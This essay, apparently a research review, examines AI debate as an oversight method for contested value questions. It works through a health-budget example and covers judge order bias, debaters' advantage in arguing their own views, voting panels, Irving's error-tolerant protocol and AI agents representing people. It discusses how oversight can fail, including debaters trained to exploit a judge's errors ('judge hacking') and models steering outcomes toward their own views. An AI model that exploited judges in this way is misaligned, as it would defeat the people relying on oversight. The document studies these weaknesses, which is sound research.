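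The judge then has to decide how much to discount for the model's sincerity. Suppose that after the debate the judge is 70% confident in the many cheap treatments, which the model also favours. That is 0.85 in log-odds. If the model's sincerity added 0.32, as in the earlier illustration, the judge should subtract 0.32 to get 0.53, or 63% confidence, and still choose the cheap treatments. A judge who subtracts 1 instead ends up at 46% and chooses the costly ones. The right correction reverses a verdict only when the judge was less than 58% confident in it, so judges who reverse verdicts they held with more confidence than that are overcorrecting.

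Nobody can yet tell judges how much to subtract for the pull of the model's own values. The published gap between aligned and misaligned ratings also reflects the strength of the side and the judge's own leaning, so subtracting all of it would lower the cheap treatments' win rate to 50% however strong the case for them was. The gap also varied between models.

The correction might even need to go in the opposite direction. GPT-5-chat rated arguments against a model's own view as clearer and better supported. A judge who rewards those qualities may already favour the misaligned side, and the warning would push that judge further toward it.

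Judges could also treat disclosure as advice. A judge who learns that a capable model favours the cheap treatments may take this as a reason to choose them. Deferring to the model is sensible on a factual question if the model is usually right, but on a contested value question it would strengthen the influence that disclosure was supposed to reduce. Researchers could test for this by giving three groups of judges the same transcripts and telling one group that the model favours A, another that it favours B, and the third nothing.

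### Swapping sides and speaking at the same time

It is easier to have the debaters swap sides and write their turns simultaneously, and to have the judge read every exchange in both orders, because these steps don't require knowing the model's view.

On factual questions, these precautions seem to make little difference to accuracy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing before mostly weaker judges. Judges were about equally accurate with sequential and simultaneous turns. Running debates in both orders didn't significantly change accuracy either, although judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debate than in other formats.

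These findings are compatible. If the correct answer comes first half the time, a preference for the first position helps as often as it hurts, so it doesn't show up in average accuracy. Randomising the order, which Kenton and colleagues conclude is enough, works for a long list of test questions. But if the health service holds a single debate about its budget, randomising only leaves to chance which patients get the advantage. The service would need a verdict from each order, and if the verdicts differed, it would know that the order had mattered.

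The service can't correct for order by a fixed amount, because the direction of the bias depends on the format. In the 2025 sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found the opposite in group discussions. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then chose an answer by majority vote. They tested ten combinations of models on 798 questions. When the stronger and weaker models had given different answers on their own, the stronger model's answer prevailed much less often if that model spoke after the weaker ones, and the group's accuracy fell.

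The difference probably comes from whether agents can change their positions. In a discussion, later speakers have read the first answer and may adopt it. Debaters with fixed sides can't, so speaking first doesn't win anyone over, and the last speaker benefits from making an argument that nobody answers.

Xu and colleagues also tried giving the agents personalities. When the stronger model spoke last, instructing it to be less agreeable restored some of its influence and made the group more accurate. On a value question, the same instruction would also make the less agreeable agent's view prevail more often. But the researchers could justify giving the stronger model more influence because it scored better on the questions, and there is no such score for deciding which view of health spending deserves more influence.

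Fixing the order leaves the sincerity advantage alone, and swapping sides can't remove it when both debaters are copies of one model.

### Debaters with opposite views

The cancellation result suggests a more direct remedy, pairing a debater that favours the cheap treatments with one that favours the costly ones. The gains from sincerity cancel completely only if they are equal. If sincerity is worth 0.40 to one debater and 0.15 to the other, the remaining 0.25 means the first debater still wins 56% of debates that would otherwise be even.

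How easily a developer could find such a pair depends on the question. The four models in the 2025 experiment seem to have agreed on most of their questions, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on nearly half of the Reddit disputes that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used. Their disagreements also seem to involve different reasons. The researchers had another model list up to five values behind each explanation. Models whose verdicts agreed shared about three of the five, and agreement on values was strongly linked to agreement on verdicts.

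The difficult cases are questions on which people disagree but every available model agrees. The models' shared view has the most influence here, because switching to another developer's model wouldn't change it. Someone would have to train an opponent that holds a different view. The experiments with Republican answers and rival encyclopedias, described earlier, show that training can shift a model's political views, at least in small models. It is unknown whether the retrained model would argue sincerely for its new view or only report it when asked.

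A specially trained opponent might also be a weaker debater, which would put its side at a disadvantage. Having the debaters swap sides and averaging the log-odds would remove the effect of the difference in skill. The effects of sincerity would still cancel, at least in the simple model used earlier, but in half the debates neither debater would be arguing sincerely.

Instructing one model to take two outlooks would take far fewer resources. *When Debate Fails* describes a method that varies a single model's instructions to bring out different viewpoints, and reports better decisions and more varied reasoning. It tested the method on strategic tasks, where some moves are better than others. On a value question, an instruction may change what a debater says without changing which side it argues best. Agents also tend to drift from assigned outlooks, so a developer can't assume that the instructions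 remove the advantage of arguing sincerely.

Another approach is to reduce the advantage itself. Training for honesty may contribute to it, and Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their 2024 study with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without also training them to be honest and harmless. Such a model might defend either health budget equally well, but it might also defend a false claim about a drug's side effects as well as a true one, so the service would lose some protection on the factual parts of the debate.

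Giving debaters opposing views does not remove the judge's influence on the outcome. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an agent assigned an empiricist outlook and one assigned a supernaturalist outlook debated whether free will exists. The researchers gave the adjudicator three sets of standards, one purely logical, one purely ethical and one mixed. They concluded that the adjudicator was the main influence on where the debate converged. Adding a third agent with another outlook narrowed the range of beliefs the agents ended up with. The researchers count this as refinement, but on free will a narrower range could equally mean that the agents had settled on what that adjudicator rewards.

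### One question under the three changes

The health service's question shows the combined effect of these changes. Suppose two developers each offer a model, one favouring the cheap treatments and the other the costly ones. As before, sincerity is worth 0.32 in log-odds, the judge leans towards the cheap treatments by 0.41, and they are easier to defend by 0.12. Suppose also that the case for the cheap treatments always comes last, which is worth another 0.30. The numbers are illustrative, and each row of the table keeps the changes above it unless noted.

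| How the service runs the debate | Cheap treatments win, if the model favours them | Cheap treatments win, if the model favours the costly ones |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model, cheap treatments argued last | 76% | 62% |
| Judge knows the model's view and makes half the right correction | 73% | 66% |
| Simultaneous turns, judge reads both orders | 67% | 59% |
| One debater from each developer, so no correction needed | 63% | 63% |

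The difference between the two columns comes from the model's view. Disclosure halves it here only because the judge makes half the right correction. A judge who made twice the right correction would reverse the difference, so that each model's favoured answer would do worse with that model than with the other. Simultaneous turns lower both columns but barely change the difference, while opposed debaters eliminate it.

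The side arguing for the cheap treatments still wins 63% of debates, and most of that lead comes from the judge's bias. With the same opposed debaters and a neutral judge, that side would win 53%.

### Letting debaters choose their side

A debater that chooses its side can avoid arguing against its own view. Kenton and colleagues tested this setup in 2024 because they thought it was closer to how developers would use these methods in training. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger had proposed, the consultant argues for the answer it believes is correct. In open debate, the protagonist argues for the answer the model gives when asked directly, and the opponent must defend the other answer.

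The researchers tested whether weak judges would notice when the model had chosen wrongly. In open consultancy, the judges mostly didn't, and the consultant persuaded them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. The improvement is worth the slight loss if training would otherwise reinforce the model's mistakes.

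On a contested question, the protagonist can't make a wrong choice for judges to catch. Letting it choose its side also doesn't change a debate between two copies of one model, because one copy argues for the model's view and the other against it either way. Kenton and colleagues could therefore reuse their earlier debates and just mark which debater was the protagonist.

Letting the model choose its side changes the effect of training, because a win then rewards the choice as well as the arguing. If the model wins more often on the side it favours only because it argues that side better, it would still learn to pick that side more often.

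Kenton and colleagues also wanted to try a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. They thought this might further improve accuracy on factual questions. On the health service's question, however, the debaters would often argue for the same answer. If each copy independently picks the cheap treatments 90% of the time, both pick them in 81% of cases, and they oppose each other in only 18%. If the cheap treatments win 70% of those contests, they win about 94% of the time overall, compared with 90% if the service had asked the model once.

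Debaters that know something about the judge may choose the judge's side instead, as they often did in the 2025 experiment. Debaters that are free to choose a side therefore tend to argue for either the model's answer or the judge's. Training could make them side with the judge more often. A model that learns to choose whatever it can argue most convincingly will choose the truth if the truth is easier to argue for, but on a value question the easiest position to argue for is often the one the judge already accepts.

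Letting models choose which side to argue is more useful for finding opponents than for running debates. If the service asks several different models to choose before any of them knows who the judge is, those that choose different sides are candidates to debate each other.

### Resolving the disagreement together

Debaters could also cooperate instead of competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models work together to find out which of them was right. The method draws on human mediation and "double crux", a technique in which people who disagree look for the specific point their disagreement depends on.

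Both models first answer each question alone, and the researchers keep only the questions on which the models disagree. At each turn, each model identifies the crux of the disagreement, states how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of models on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one model had started with the correct answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate. The improvement was 21.3 percentage points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Judges were right 57.0% of the time when they saw separate explanations from the two models, with no exchange between them.

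The researchers also used the GPT-4o and Claude pair to compare judges of different strength. The weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher than with debate, while the two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching the models disagree, but weaker judges may be better off with an answer the models have already agreed on.

With GPT-4o-mini judging, the models reached agreement in 607 of 619 exchanges, and the judge accepted 605 of the agreed answers. The judge therefore had little effect on the result, which depended on which model gave way. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves and Claude in 46%, and the researchers say Claude dominated the pair's performance. Always taking the initial answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more than the 62.1% from joint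 resolution. However, a supervisor without an answer key might not know which model was more accurate.

Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an "agreement trap". Their argument that joint resolution beats debate for weak judges requires models to be well calibrated, meaning more confident when they are right. Neither idea applies to the health service's question, because it has no answer key. If one model persuades the other that cheap treatments are best, nobody can check whether they have found something out or fallen into a trap. The less flexible model's view would usually win, as GPT-4.1's did with Gemini in the Reddit disputes.

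Agreement is worth more when the models reach it independently. Suppose each of two models matches what people would endorse on 70% of two-sided questions. If their errors are unrelated and they agree before talking, the chance that their shared answer matches is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%.

If two models are each right 70% of the time on two-answer questions and always answer alike because they are copies, an answer they agree on is 70% likely to be right. If one repeats the other's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, the likelihood is about 75%. Agreement after a discussion is harder to interpret, because one model has read the other's answer and may just have deferred to it. On contested questions, nobody knows how often each model is right.

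The search for a crux may be more useful than the agreement. Two models discussing the health budget might find that they disagree about how many patients a cheap treatment would save, which they could look up. Or they might agree on every number and disagree only about whether the sickest should come first. The service would then know which part of the decision evidence can't settle. The current method rarely produces this result, since only 12 of those 619 exchanges ended in disagreement and the models are instructed to aim for a shared correct answer. A version for value questions could instruct the models to stop once they had found the crux, and not to adopt each other's answers. No published study appears to have tested this.

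### More than two voices

Two-sided debate also leaves out everyone who holds a third view. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system that stages a round-table discussion among several personas. The user enters a topic, and GPT-4 generates personas with different professions and backgrounds. In each round, every persona makes one argument of up to 200 words after reading what the others have said. The user can edit, remove or add personas.

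The researchers recruited 40 people aged 18 to 34 to explore eight topics, including abortion and universal basic income. Each person used the persona system for four topics and, for the other four, a search tool that listed arguments for and against side by side. The researchers used an eye tracker to measure how much of each person's reading went to arguments they disagreed with, adjusting for the number of personas on each side. Participants gave their opinion on each topic before and after exploring it.

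The personas did not significantly increase attention to opposing arguments or move people further from their original views than the search tool did. The persona system did weaken the usual pattern in which people with a strong general tendency to seek out agreeable information read less of the other side. The system was less effective the more familiar people were with a topic, and participants who knew a topic well paid less attention when later rounds added little. Shi and colleagues caution that the debates contained less information per screen than the search results, which may have lowered the measured attention.

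For a health service, failing to change opinions isn't necessarily a fault. The service would want to know whether patients had considered more of the options, which this experiment didn't measure. *Debate-to-Write* (2025) offers some evidence on the range of arguments. It gave agents personas with different beliefs and had them plan an essay together, which produced more diverse and more persuasive arguments. The added persuasiveness has a drawback here, because whoever chooses the personas also chooses which positions benefit from it.

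In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues varied the age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality of AI debaters across 131 moral dilemmas about relationships. These personas affected both the debaters' starting positions and the outcomes of the debates. An organiser could therefore tilt the result by choosing the debaters, without changing the rules.

The model's prior view can also enter, less obviously, through the personas. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 to describe each persona's background without stating a position, partly to avoid stereotypes. The model then has to supply the opinions of a nurse, an economist or a hospital manager about the budget. If it is biased towards the cheap treatments, it might give all three that opinion, and a reader would see three professions in agreement. The service could check for this by asking each persona for its position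 before the discussion starts. It could also let patients write some of the personas, including the reasons they would want to hear.

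## Changes to who judges and what is reported

Even if patients write some of the personas, a single judge still picks the winner. The health service could replace that judge with a panel, or it could stop announcing a winner on questions where people's values differ.

### Panels that vote

If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right about 87% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

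Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) see panels of judges as a possible defence against judge hacking, in which debaters learn to win by exploiting a judge's errors. In Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse panels may reduce that risk. In a talk on the same idea, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) added that panels help when their members' errors are fairly unrelated but can amplify a shared bias.

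In their 2026 follow-up, Carro and colleagues tested panels on factual questions. They took judgements that people had made individually, before and after reading a debate, and counted them as votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debates and 65.3% afterwards, the best result of any method they tried with people.

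Most of that gain came from the debates, since single judges improved by 16 percentage points, compared with 19 for either kind of vote. In the pooled data, individuals were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting seems to have added one to four points.

Voting did not make AI panels significantly more accurate. The researchers gave each AI judge a true or false belief about the topic and set up every panel so that one belief had a majority of one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% under simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting, but chance could explain both increases. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

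Copies of one model probably make too many of the same mistakes for voting to help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how closely AI judges' errors match, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 within panels of a single Qwen3 model and 0.66–0.71 within panels of a single MiniMax model. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation ρ are worth about

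*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04 judges, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.35. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have done with independent errors, so choosing models from different developers doesn't fully solve the problem.

### Panels that discuss

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss each debate for three rounds. Some panels had to reach a consensus, while in others each judge gave its own final answer. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models from three developers, and their members had different demographic personas.

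| Panel | Accuracy after the debate | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, consensus required | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The fall under forced consensus and the rise in the diverse panels were statistically significant, but the small fall among seven free copies was not. Diverse panels of three showed a weaker benefit that could be due to chance. The diverse panels had both different models and different personas, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

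Judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. In panels of three copies that were free to disagree, minority judges changed their answer 25% of the time and majority judges 8%. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%. In uniform panels, minority judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels of seven, where 28% of mistaken minority judges switched to the right answer and only 11% of correct ones switched to the wrong one.

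Discussion did little to improve people's accuracy. When groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

None of these panels faced a debater trained to exploit them. The debaters defended statements the researchers had assigned, so the results show how panels handle ordinary arguments. Judge hacking is a worst case, and the judges on a panel that does well on average might still share a weakness that a debater could be trained to exploit.

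### Accuracy and representation

Carro and colleagues left value questions out of this experiment. They point out that a change in judges' opinions wouldn't by itself mean the judges had improved, and that value questions would need other measures, such as bias and fairness. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda also leaves out value questions. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists confidence weighting, pooled judgements and discussion among judges as open problems, on the assumption that an AI system's outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know.

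Voting improves accuracy because unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out. This helps when seven people disagree about how many patients a treatment saves, since most of the variation in their answers is error. But when they disagree about whether the sickest should come first, voting removes variation that the health service needs to know about.

The majority verdict of a larger panel reflects less of the public's disagreement. Suppose 60% of the public favour many cheap treatments and 40% favour a few costly ones. A majority of seven randomly chosen people will favour the cheap treatments 71% of the time, and a majority of 101 people will do so 98% of the time. That increase would be very useful on a factual question that people get right 60% of the time, but here it means that the panel reports the majority's view more reliably and the 40% almost never get their way.

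Weighting judges' votes by confidence also means something different on value questions. In the debates about facts, confident judges were more often right, so there was good reason to count their votes more heavily. On the health budget, one person who is 90% confident would outvote two who are 40% confident. Strong feeling may deserve extra weight when someone has more at stake, but it can equally come from never having considered the other side.

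The discussion results are just as hard to apply to contested value questions. Diverse panels did better because mistaken judges in the minority often changed their minds and correct ones usually held firm. When there is no correct answer, the same changes of mind would show only how often minorities give way. Requiring consensus would be especially misleading, since a unanimous verdict might include several judges who had given up rather than agreed.

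### Choosing the members

Changing one judge's belief can change a panel's verdict. For each debate, Carro and colleagues ran two panels, each made up of three copies of the same model, that differed only in the belief given to one copy. When two copies held the true belief, the majority was right 92.6% of the time after the debate. The average across both kinds of panel was 49.0%, which implies that the majority was right only about 5% of the time when two copies held the false belief.

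On a factual question, whoever appoints the panel should look for members who are likely to be right and whose mistakes differ. For the health service's question, it is less clear what to look for. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed "jury learning", which *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes as sampling populations according to their relevance to the decision. Patients who need the costly treatments are surely relevant, but so are taxpayers and people who don't yet know they will fall ill next year.

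Suppose the service reserves three of its panel's seven seats for patients who need the costly treatments, each of whom has a 10% chance of favouring the cheap ones. The other four members come from the general public, and each has a 60% chance of favouring the cheap treatments. The cheap treatments then win a majority 23% of the time, down from 71% when all seven members come from the public. Both panels are defensible and neither is mistaken about any fact, so the choice of panel largely determines the budget.

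With an AI panel, the service would choose models instead of people. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models is diverse in the sense Carro and colleagues tested, but its members don't represent any part of the public. Models from different developers also agreed on most of the questions in the 2025 experiment. The service could give the judges personas to represent patients and taxpayers, but it would then have to decide which personas to include and check that each one judged the way the people it represented would.

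### Allowing for errors in human judgement

A panel is meant to reduce errors before they reach the verdict. Irving's protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead assumes that some human answers will be wrong and is designed to keep them from deciding the debate.

In the theory, a debate breaks a large question into smaller ones until it reaches questions that people can answer directly. Irving assumes that people's answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, measured over some distribution of questions μ, but that nobody knows which answers are wrong. The protocol then gives the challenger an unusual power:

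1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks the questions on which he will overrule people, where *R*(*x*) = 1 means that question *x* is marked.
3. He may mark only a small share of questions, so that P(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε when *x* is drawn from μ.
4. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

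Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, Bob overrules it and wins. But if she has eleven arguments that are each sufficient and each depend on a different human answer, at least one survives. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument holds up against that many errors. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits.

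Writing out Bob's rule for every possible question would be impractical, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each answer. The organisers can sample questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers, and they reset Cliff after each question to keep the rule consistent.

The choice of μ matters a great deal because trained debaters could steer towards strange questions on which people are often wrong. People may be right about nearly all the questions they meet in ordinary life, but that would then give little protection. Irving notes that organisers can observe which questions the debaters reach, but must still assume something about how often people get those questions right.

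### Dai's objection to the error limit

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but Dai pointed out that many important questions have no source of true answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving suggested two ways forward. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can give better answers than usual. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of the error rate, but this requires knowing μ, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress in some field, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing", because it bases a safety limit on what is competitive rather than what is safe.

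Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If Alice makes a claim about one program, Bob can overrule every answer relevant to it, because those are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the claim without the oracle. The analogy requires Bob to choose what to overrule after seeing the question. Dai asked whether he does, and in the version with Cliff he does.

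The same difficulty may arise with the health service's question. Human answers about whether the sickest should come first are a very small part of everything people get asked, so Bob might be able to overrule all of them. Alice would then fail to establish her case, whether she argued for funding the cheap treatments or the costly ones. Ending without a verdict might be reasonable here, but the protocol would also end without one on a moral question that almost everyone answers alike, if the relevant answers were equally rare.

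### Differences that are not errors

Irving's protocol needs a correct answer that people sometimes miss. Suppose 40% of people would put the sickest first and 60% would not. Someone would have to decide that the majority is right before calling the 40% mistaken. If both groups are counted as correct, Bob has no mistake to correct.

Neither of Irving's methods for setting ε avoids this problem. The first, asking better-informed people for more careful answers, should reduce mistakes about a drug's side effects, but the two groups may still disagree as much as before after careful thought. The second needs some sign that the system is still making progress, which in AI research could be a successful experiment. On the health budget, a developer might count a clear verdict as progress, and would then lower ε until the debates produced one.

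Overruling human answers could still be useful in a different form. The service could collect one set of answers from people who put the sickest first and another from people who don't, and run the debate once with each set. If the same budget won both times, its success would not depend on which group was right. If the result changed, the service would learn which value judgement had changed it. This would test whether a conclusion holds across different values, whereas Irving's version tests whether it holds despite mistakes. A debater's advantage in arguing for what it believes could still affect both runs.

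### Sorting questions before the debate

A service that treats contested questions differently has to recognise them first. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a test of how well models judge the values in a text. The test has 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages, on public issues such as migration, religion and bioethics.

People first labelled each issue as global or regional, then as consensus or pluralism. An issue counted as consensus if law, science or ethical convention gave it a widely accepted answer within its region, and as pluralism if the conclusion depended on people's beliefs. On consensus issues, the annotators checked whether the answer kept to the accepted position, and whether it excused misconduct or hid a bias by selecting information. On pluralism issues, they checked whether the answer respected local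 laws and culture, and whether it left out important perspectives or pushed one side.

A debate system could use the same two steps. A judge would pick a winner on whether officials may move their friends up the waiting list, but the system would report both positions on the question about cheap and costly treatments.

AI models don't yet do this kind of judging reliably. Ten leading models were right about 70–76% of the time when given only a definition of appropriate values, and 74–83% when given the detailed checks. The checks also made some models much too strict, with GPT-5.2's accuracy on acceptable answers falling from 92% to 37%. In their weakest areas, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes required several perspectives on topics where the culture concerned had a broad consensus.

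Sorting is also a value judgement when the boundary depends on the region. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro imitate people from ten countries and judge 500 answers, and some pairs of these personas agreed on fewer than 70% of them. The paper gives the example of LGBT issues, which people may see as a matter of individual rights in one country and as a violation of traditional morality in another. If a region's majority view counts as a consensus, the system will mark a dissenter's position as wrong, even though it would count as a reasonable perspective elsewhere.

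Two native speakers annotated each item, and a third resolved their disagreements. When a disagreement could not be resolved, the researchers replaced the item. Replacing these items makes the test cleaner, but it removes cases where people disagree about whether an answer is acceptable, which are the cases a sorting system most needs to recognise.

Another approach is to predict disagreement from records of people disagreeing. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied how people identify the values behind an argument. For example, one annotator linked an argument for multi-party politics to equal opportunity, while another linked it to achievement and personal security. The researchers compared two methods. One predicted each annotator's labels and checked whether the predictions differed, and the other learned directly which arguments divided the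 annotators.

The direct method was far better. Its best version scored 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged cases that were divisive with the share of divisive cases it found. Predicting individuals scored at most 0.36, below the 0.51 from random guessing. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers could balance the training examples only for the direct method. Still, the result suggests that a service might do better to train a model on records of real disagreements than to ask a panel of simulated people whether a question is contested.

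The four annotators who supplied the data all had a Western background, and they labelled the reasons behind arguments instead of choosing between policies. The best version also did worse on the values annotators disagreed on most often. A sorter trained this way could miss a disagreement that is obvious to people outside the annotators' group.

Wrongly treating a consensus question as plural gives more legitimacy than it deserves to a bad position, such as support for discriminating between identical job applicants. Wrongly treating the health budget as a consensus question can lead people to mistake the judge's verdict for the one right answer. A model's own view may also affect which questions it treats as settled, so the debater's developer should not alone decide which questions get a verdict.

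### Reporting the split and both cases

Once the service knows a question is contested, it could publish the panel's votes and the best argument for each position. Patients would then see that the panel split five to two, not only that it favored the cheap treatments.

The service would have to say who had voted, because a split among copies of one model mostly shows how variable that model's answers are, while a split among people gives some evidence of public opinion. Seven people are a very small sample, though. If 60% of the public favour the cheap treatments, seven random members will divide five–two or more strongly in their favour 42% of the time. With seven people, the margin of error is roughly 36 percentage points either way, compared with three for a survey of 1,000. The service might survey people before and after they read the debate to see how much the arguments changed their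 answers.

If one model writes both cases, it will probably write a better one for the side it favours, and a reader may conclude that there is less to be said for the other side. Using debaters with opposed views would help, as would asking supporters of each position to correct the case made for it. For example, a patient who needs a costly treatment could replace an argument about medical innovation with one about people who have no other option.

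Publishing how the votes split doesn't stop training from amplifying the model's view. Rewarding each side with its share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did in mathematics, still favours the side with more votes. To preserve the split, a developer would need to reward something else, such as describing both positions in terms their supporters accept.

### Withholding a verdict

The service could also decline to name a winner. On factual questions, confidence is a reasonable guide to when to do this. When Carro and colleagues kept only people's more confident judgements after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% for all judgements to 74% for those with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 gave 75% accuracy but left only 28% of the judgements.

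On a contested question, a confidence threshold would publish the verdict only when the judges felt sure, but a panel can be sure because it contains only people who agree. A better rule would withhold a verdict when something other than the arguments seemed to have decided it, for example if the verdict changed with the order of speaking, the debaters' prior views or the membership of the panel. The 2025 results suggest that this rule would withhold many verdicts, since the judge often favoured the second speaker. It would still not detect a bias shared by every available model and judge.

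If the judge withholds a verdict during training, the model gets no reward for either answer. The debate then leaves the model's view in place without amplifying it, so a user who asks about the health budget may still get the model's usual recommendation. The developer would need to train the model separately to explain that the question is contested.

The service still needs a budget. Withholding the verdict shows the service that it can't get a decision from the debate, and the decision then passes to officials, a vote or some other public process.

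### Agents that speak for people

Few patients have time to attend a long series of public meetings about drug budgets. Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could help by representing individuals. An agent interviews a person about an issue, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate AI model drafts a policy for the group.

In the first version, agents representing simulated people wrote rules for large groups of AI agents. These representatives agreed too easily, ending all 1,000 discussions as early as possible, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the resulting statements. The researchers then had the representatives divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. This is closer to the health service's problem and, unlike a two-sided debate, allows a compromise.

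The researchers next ran 5,947 budget discussions to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the agent's simulated person preferred. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the amounts they wanted, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Being more analytical made no significant difference.

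These advantages have nothing to do with the merits of a budget. A patient who knows to ask for a stubborn, long-winded agent would get more of the money for their own priorities, and so might one who can pay for a better model. The researchers suggest limits, such as a cap on how much each agent can say, but haven't tested them. If everyone made their agent stubborn, the advantage might cancel out, but perhaps the agents would no longer have any real discussion.

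In the main study, 746 Americans tried three processes for writing AI safety budgets. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent spoke for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They rated the three side by side on a ten-point scale, giving direct participation 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated the first two about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

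Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, as measured by a questionnaire after each process. On the side-by-side ratings, the agents closed a little over half of the gap. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one "felt like my agent was steamrolled". Among participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the system.

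These ratings show that people found the process acceptable, but not that the budgets reflected what they wanted. Each participant was the only human involved, and the other four voices belonged to simulated people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried.

People also changed their own preferred budgets after every process, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this change may come from useful reflection. But a person who is absent can't reconsider during the discussion, and the agent may keep defending a view that the person would have dropped. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it. For example, the health service could let agents explore many possible budgets and then ask the patients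 themselves to vote on the results.

The model's own view could still influence those budgets. In the study with people, Gemini 3.6 Flash both represented the participants and drafted the policy. In earlier experiments, agents playing assigned roles drifted towards the view of their underlying model. The service could test for this by giving the same interviews to two systems whose models favour different treatments. If the systems proposed different budgets, the patients' answers could not explain the difference.
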